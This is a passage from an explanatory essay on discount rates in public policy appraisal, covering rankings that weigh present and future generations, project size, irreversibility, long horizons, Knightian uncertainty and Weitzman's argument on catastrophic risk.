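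In *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (2009), Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden treat this result as evidence against the discounted sum itself, because any positive δ has the same effect even though a steady path is available. But the model leaves out technical progress. In this example, progress that raised output by more than 0.15% a year would turn the decline into growth. The objection is therefore strongest for a society that can't count on such progress.

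### Giving weight to both the present and the far future

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed in 1996 that neither the present nor the far future should decide every comparison. Discounting fails this test. At 1.5% a year, everything after year 500 can contribute at most 1/1,710 of the largest possible total. If one plan's discounted total through year 500 is ahead by more than that, nothing that happens later can change the ranking. The long-run average also fails, because changing what happens to any finite number of generations doesn't affect it.

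Chichilnisky's rankings add a second term to the discounted sum, such as the level at which wellbeing finally settles. This can leave a planner without a best plan. Suppose a fishery recovers whenever people stop overfishing. Overfishing for one more year raises the discounted sum and doesn't affect the final level, so stopping a year later is always better. But never stopping is worse, because the fishery then collapses.

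Asheim and colleagues instead give weight to the present only if it is worse off than the future. They start from the mild condition that a sacrifice by the present to raise a steady future level for every later generation can't make things worse, as long as the present stays better off. For example, the present generation might drop from 10 to 8 to raise every later one from 4 to 5. At 1.5% a year and 30 years to a generation, a discounter adds 1.78 times the future level to the present one. This gives 17.1 without the sacrifice and 16.9 with it, so the discounter rejects it. Under the rule of Asheim and colleagues, the two futures are worth 4 and 5, so the sacrifice is an improvement.

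This rule breaks Koopmans's condition that the trade-off between the first two periods must not depend on later ones. Asheim and colleagues think this condition is ethically the weakest of his assumptions. The rule would also see no improvement if the present generation's wellbeing rose from 10 to 20 and nobody else lost anything. Asheim and colleagues prove that, given a mild continuity requirement, any ranking that meets their own condition has this defect.

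### Three conditions for a present value

All these rules assume that the planner knows how well off each generation will be, but officials appraising a project know much less. Freeman and Groom require that value scales with a project's size, that the values of separate projects add up, and that analysts can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability.

If all three conditions hold, each possible state of the economy at each date has a weight π that is the same for every project. The present value of an uncertain benefit b is then the expected value of b·π. The weight is typically higher in states where people are poor. Discount rates summarise these weights, which may not exist if a condition fails.

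### Projects that change the economy

Scaling fails for very large projects because a large benefit makes its recipients richer, so each further pound does them less good, while a large cost makes each further pound harder to give up. In one of Freeman and Groom's examples, people consume £25,000 each today and about £30,500 in ten years. If δ is 0.5% and η is 2, the Ramsey rate is 4.5%. The table compares the present value at that rate with the most that people could pay without lowering total wellbeing.

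| Benefit per person in ten years | Present value at 4.5% | Most worth paying today |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | £64 | £63 |
| £1,000 | £638 | £603 |
| £5,000 | £3,188 | £2,469 |
| £10,000 | £6,376 | £4,029 |

The last row is equivalent to a discount rate of 9.1%. But few projects are that large. With an η of 2, the ordinary present value is more than 10% too high only if the benefit exceeds 5.6% of future consumption, which for 45 million adults would be about £77 billion a year. Freeman and Groom conclude that size alone rarely makes the standard method unreliable, even for projects that ministers call transformational.

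Projects that change growth are harder to appraise because the discount rate depends on growth. Suppose a programme raises growth from 1.5% to 1.6% a year for a century, with δ at 0.5% and η at 1.25. The Ramsey rate is 2.375% without the programme and 2.5% with it. At the lower rate, the extra consumption in year 100 is worth 4.4% of a year's consumption today, and at the higher rate 3.9%. Comparing wellbeing directly gives 4.1%, so neither rate is correct. The gap between the two estimates is small here, but it widens as the programme's effect on growth increases.

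Adding up separate net present values gives the wrong total when projects depend on each other. A railway might lose £20 million on its own and a housing estate £10 million, while the two together gain £50 million. If separate departments appraise them, each will reject its own project, even though the two together are worthwhile. Freeman and Groom think one department should be made to count the joint benefit, because no change to the discount rate would account for it correctly.

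Discounting also works badly when a choice is irreversible and waiting would bring useful information. In the wetland example, waiting ten years to decide about the port was worth £5.6 million. Suppose ecologists were less certain, and the wetland might be worth nothing or £35 million instead of £5 million or £30 million. The average is the same, so draining it now still has an expected value of £2.5 million, but waiting would be worth £7.4 million. Greater uncertainty increases the value of waiting, whereas adding a risk premium to the discount rate would reduce it.

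The largest projects often combine several of these problems, so Freeman and Groom recommend that the Treasury appraise them by explicit welfare analysis, comparing people's wellbeing with and without the project. In their survey, 57% of the 74 people who answered the relevant question opposed a special discount rate for transformational projects, and 27% favoured one.

### Dates beyond 125 years

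Even a small project becomes hard to value if its effects last long enough, because small errors in the discount rate compound and nobody can estimate the rate to within 0.3 percentage points. Freeman and Groom calculate the error from using 3% when the true rate is 2.7%. The present value would be 6% too low for a benefit in 20 years, 25% for one in 100 years, 44% in 200 and 69% in 400.

A declining discount rate doesn't solve this, because how fast it should fall depends on small choices in modelling growth. Agreeing on the right δ also becomes harder when everyone affected belongs to a later generation. Freeman and Groom therefore treat 125 years as the absolute limit for standard discounting. Irish guidance, however, gives rates for effects more than 275 years away.

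In Britain the question matters most for nuclear waste. One survey respondent reported that when the Treasury raised the discount rate, the defence ministry's provision for disposing of nuclear submarines turned a large deficit into a large surplus, even though the submarines were no easier to dispose of.

### Outcomes without reliable probabilities

For some events, nobody can list the outcomes or give them meaningful probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Freeman and Groom give possible examples, including extreme climate change, very deadly pandemics and catastrophic disruption from AI or nanotechnology. They call discounting "toothless" in such cases and mention methods based on minimax regret, in which a planner chooses the option whose worst possible regret is smallest.

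Suppose a defence costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100. A planner who builds it unnecessarily regrets 10, and one who doesn't build it before a disaster regrets 90, so a planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret builds it. But that choice would be the same even if the disaster had a one in a billion chance of happening. Freeman and Groom describe such methods as complex and largely untested, and warn that people often claim Knightian uncertainty when probabilities are only hard to estimate.

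Weitzman argued in 2009 that the sum can break down even when analysts do have probabilities. Suppose the chance that a catastrophe cuts consumption below a tenth of today's level is 1 in 10,000, the chance that it falls below a hundredth is 1 in 100,000, and so on. If η is 2, an extra unit of consumption does 100 times as much good at a tenth of today's level and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth. Each step makes the disaster ten times less likely but an extra unit a hundred times more valuable. The expected value of an extra unit is therefore infinite, and multiplying it by any positive discount factor leaves it infinite. Taken literally, the result means that people today should give up almost everything to secure a little more consumption in the worst case.

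The result depends on how fast the probabilities fall. If each step were a thousand times less likely than the one before, the expected value would be finite. Weitzman argued that limited evidence about extreme warming can't rule out the slower decline. Nordhaus replied that the infinite value arises only under special conditions, one of which is that the value of an extra unit grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. An analyst can keep the value finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, but the answer then depends largely on the minimum chosen. In this example, with consumption otherwise the same as today's, an extra unit is worth about 1.2 if the minimum is a hundredth of today's level and 21 if it is a ten-thousandth.

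### Weights without a discount rate

In *Reflections on What Financial Economics Can and Can't Teach Us* (2023), the economist Deborah Lucas goes further than Freeman and Groom. She favours market rates for ordinary public investments such as hospitals and bridges, but for policies whose effects last many decades or centuries, she calls present value "an intrinsically unreliable measure of value". She thinks no choice of rate can correct this. Analysts commonly use both 1% and 3%, and the present value of a dollar due in 100 years is about seven times higher at 1% than at 3%.

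Lucas points out that governments rarely calculate the present value of national defence or national parks, and instead decide through politics how much they are willing to pay. For climate change, she suggests setting a target and raising or lowering the carbon price according to whether emissions are falling fast enough. Officials would then need discounting only for shorter-term choices, such as whether to build solar or wind farms, where comparable private investments exist. Tarsney also wants to stop using a discount rate for climate policy, and would consider separately the kinds of harm involved and the limits of what present people owe.

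These proposals avoid the errors of compounding a single uncertain rate, but they still require judgements about how much future people count. Freeman and Groom's welfare calculation for large projects includes a δ of 0.5%, which reduces the weight of a person's wellbeing to 37% over 200 years. Lucas accepts that any way of choosing a public discount rate implicitly weights different generations, and the same is true of choosing a target. Willingness to pay shares a weakness that Broome found in voting, since future people can't take part in either.

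Suppose a government adopts a climate target that costs 1 trillion today and expects it to prevent 20 trillion of damage in 150 years. If that is its only reason for the target, its choice implies a discount rate of at most 2%. If it can't estimate the damage, it still has to decide how much to spend, but nobody can infer from that decision how much weight it gave to the people who will live then.
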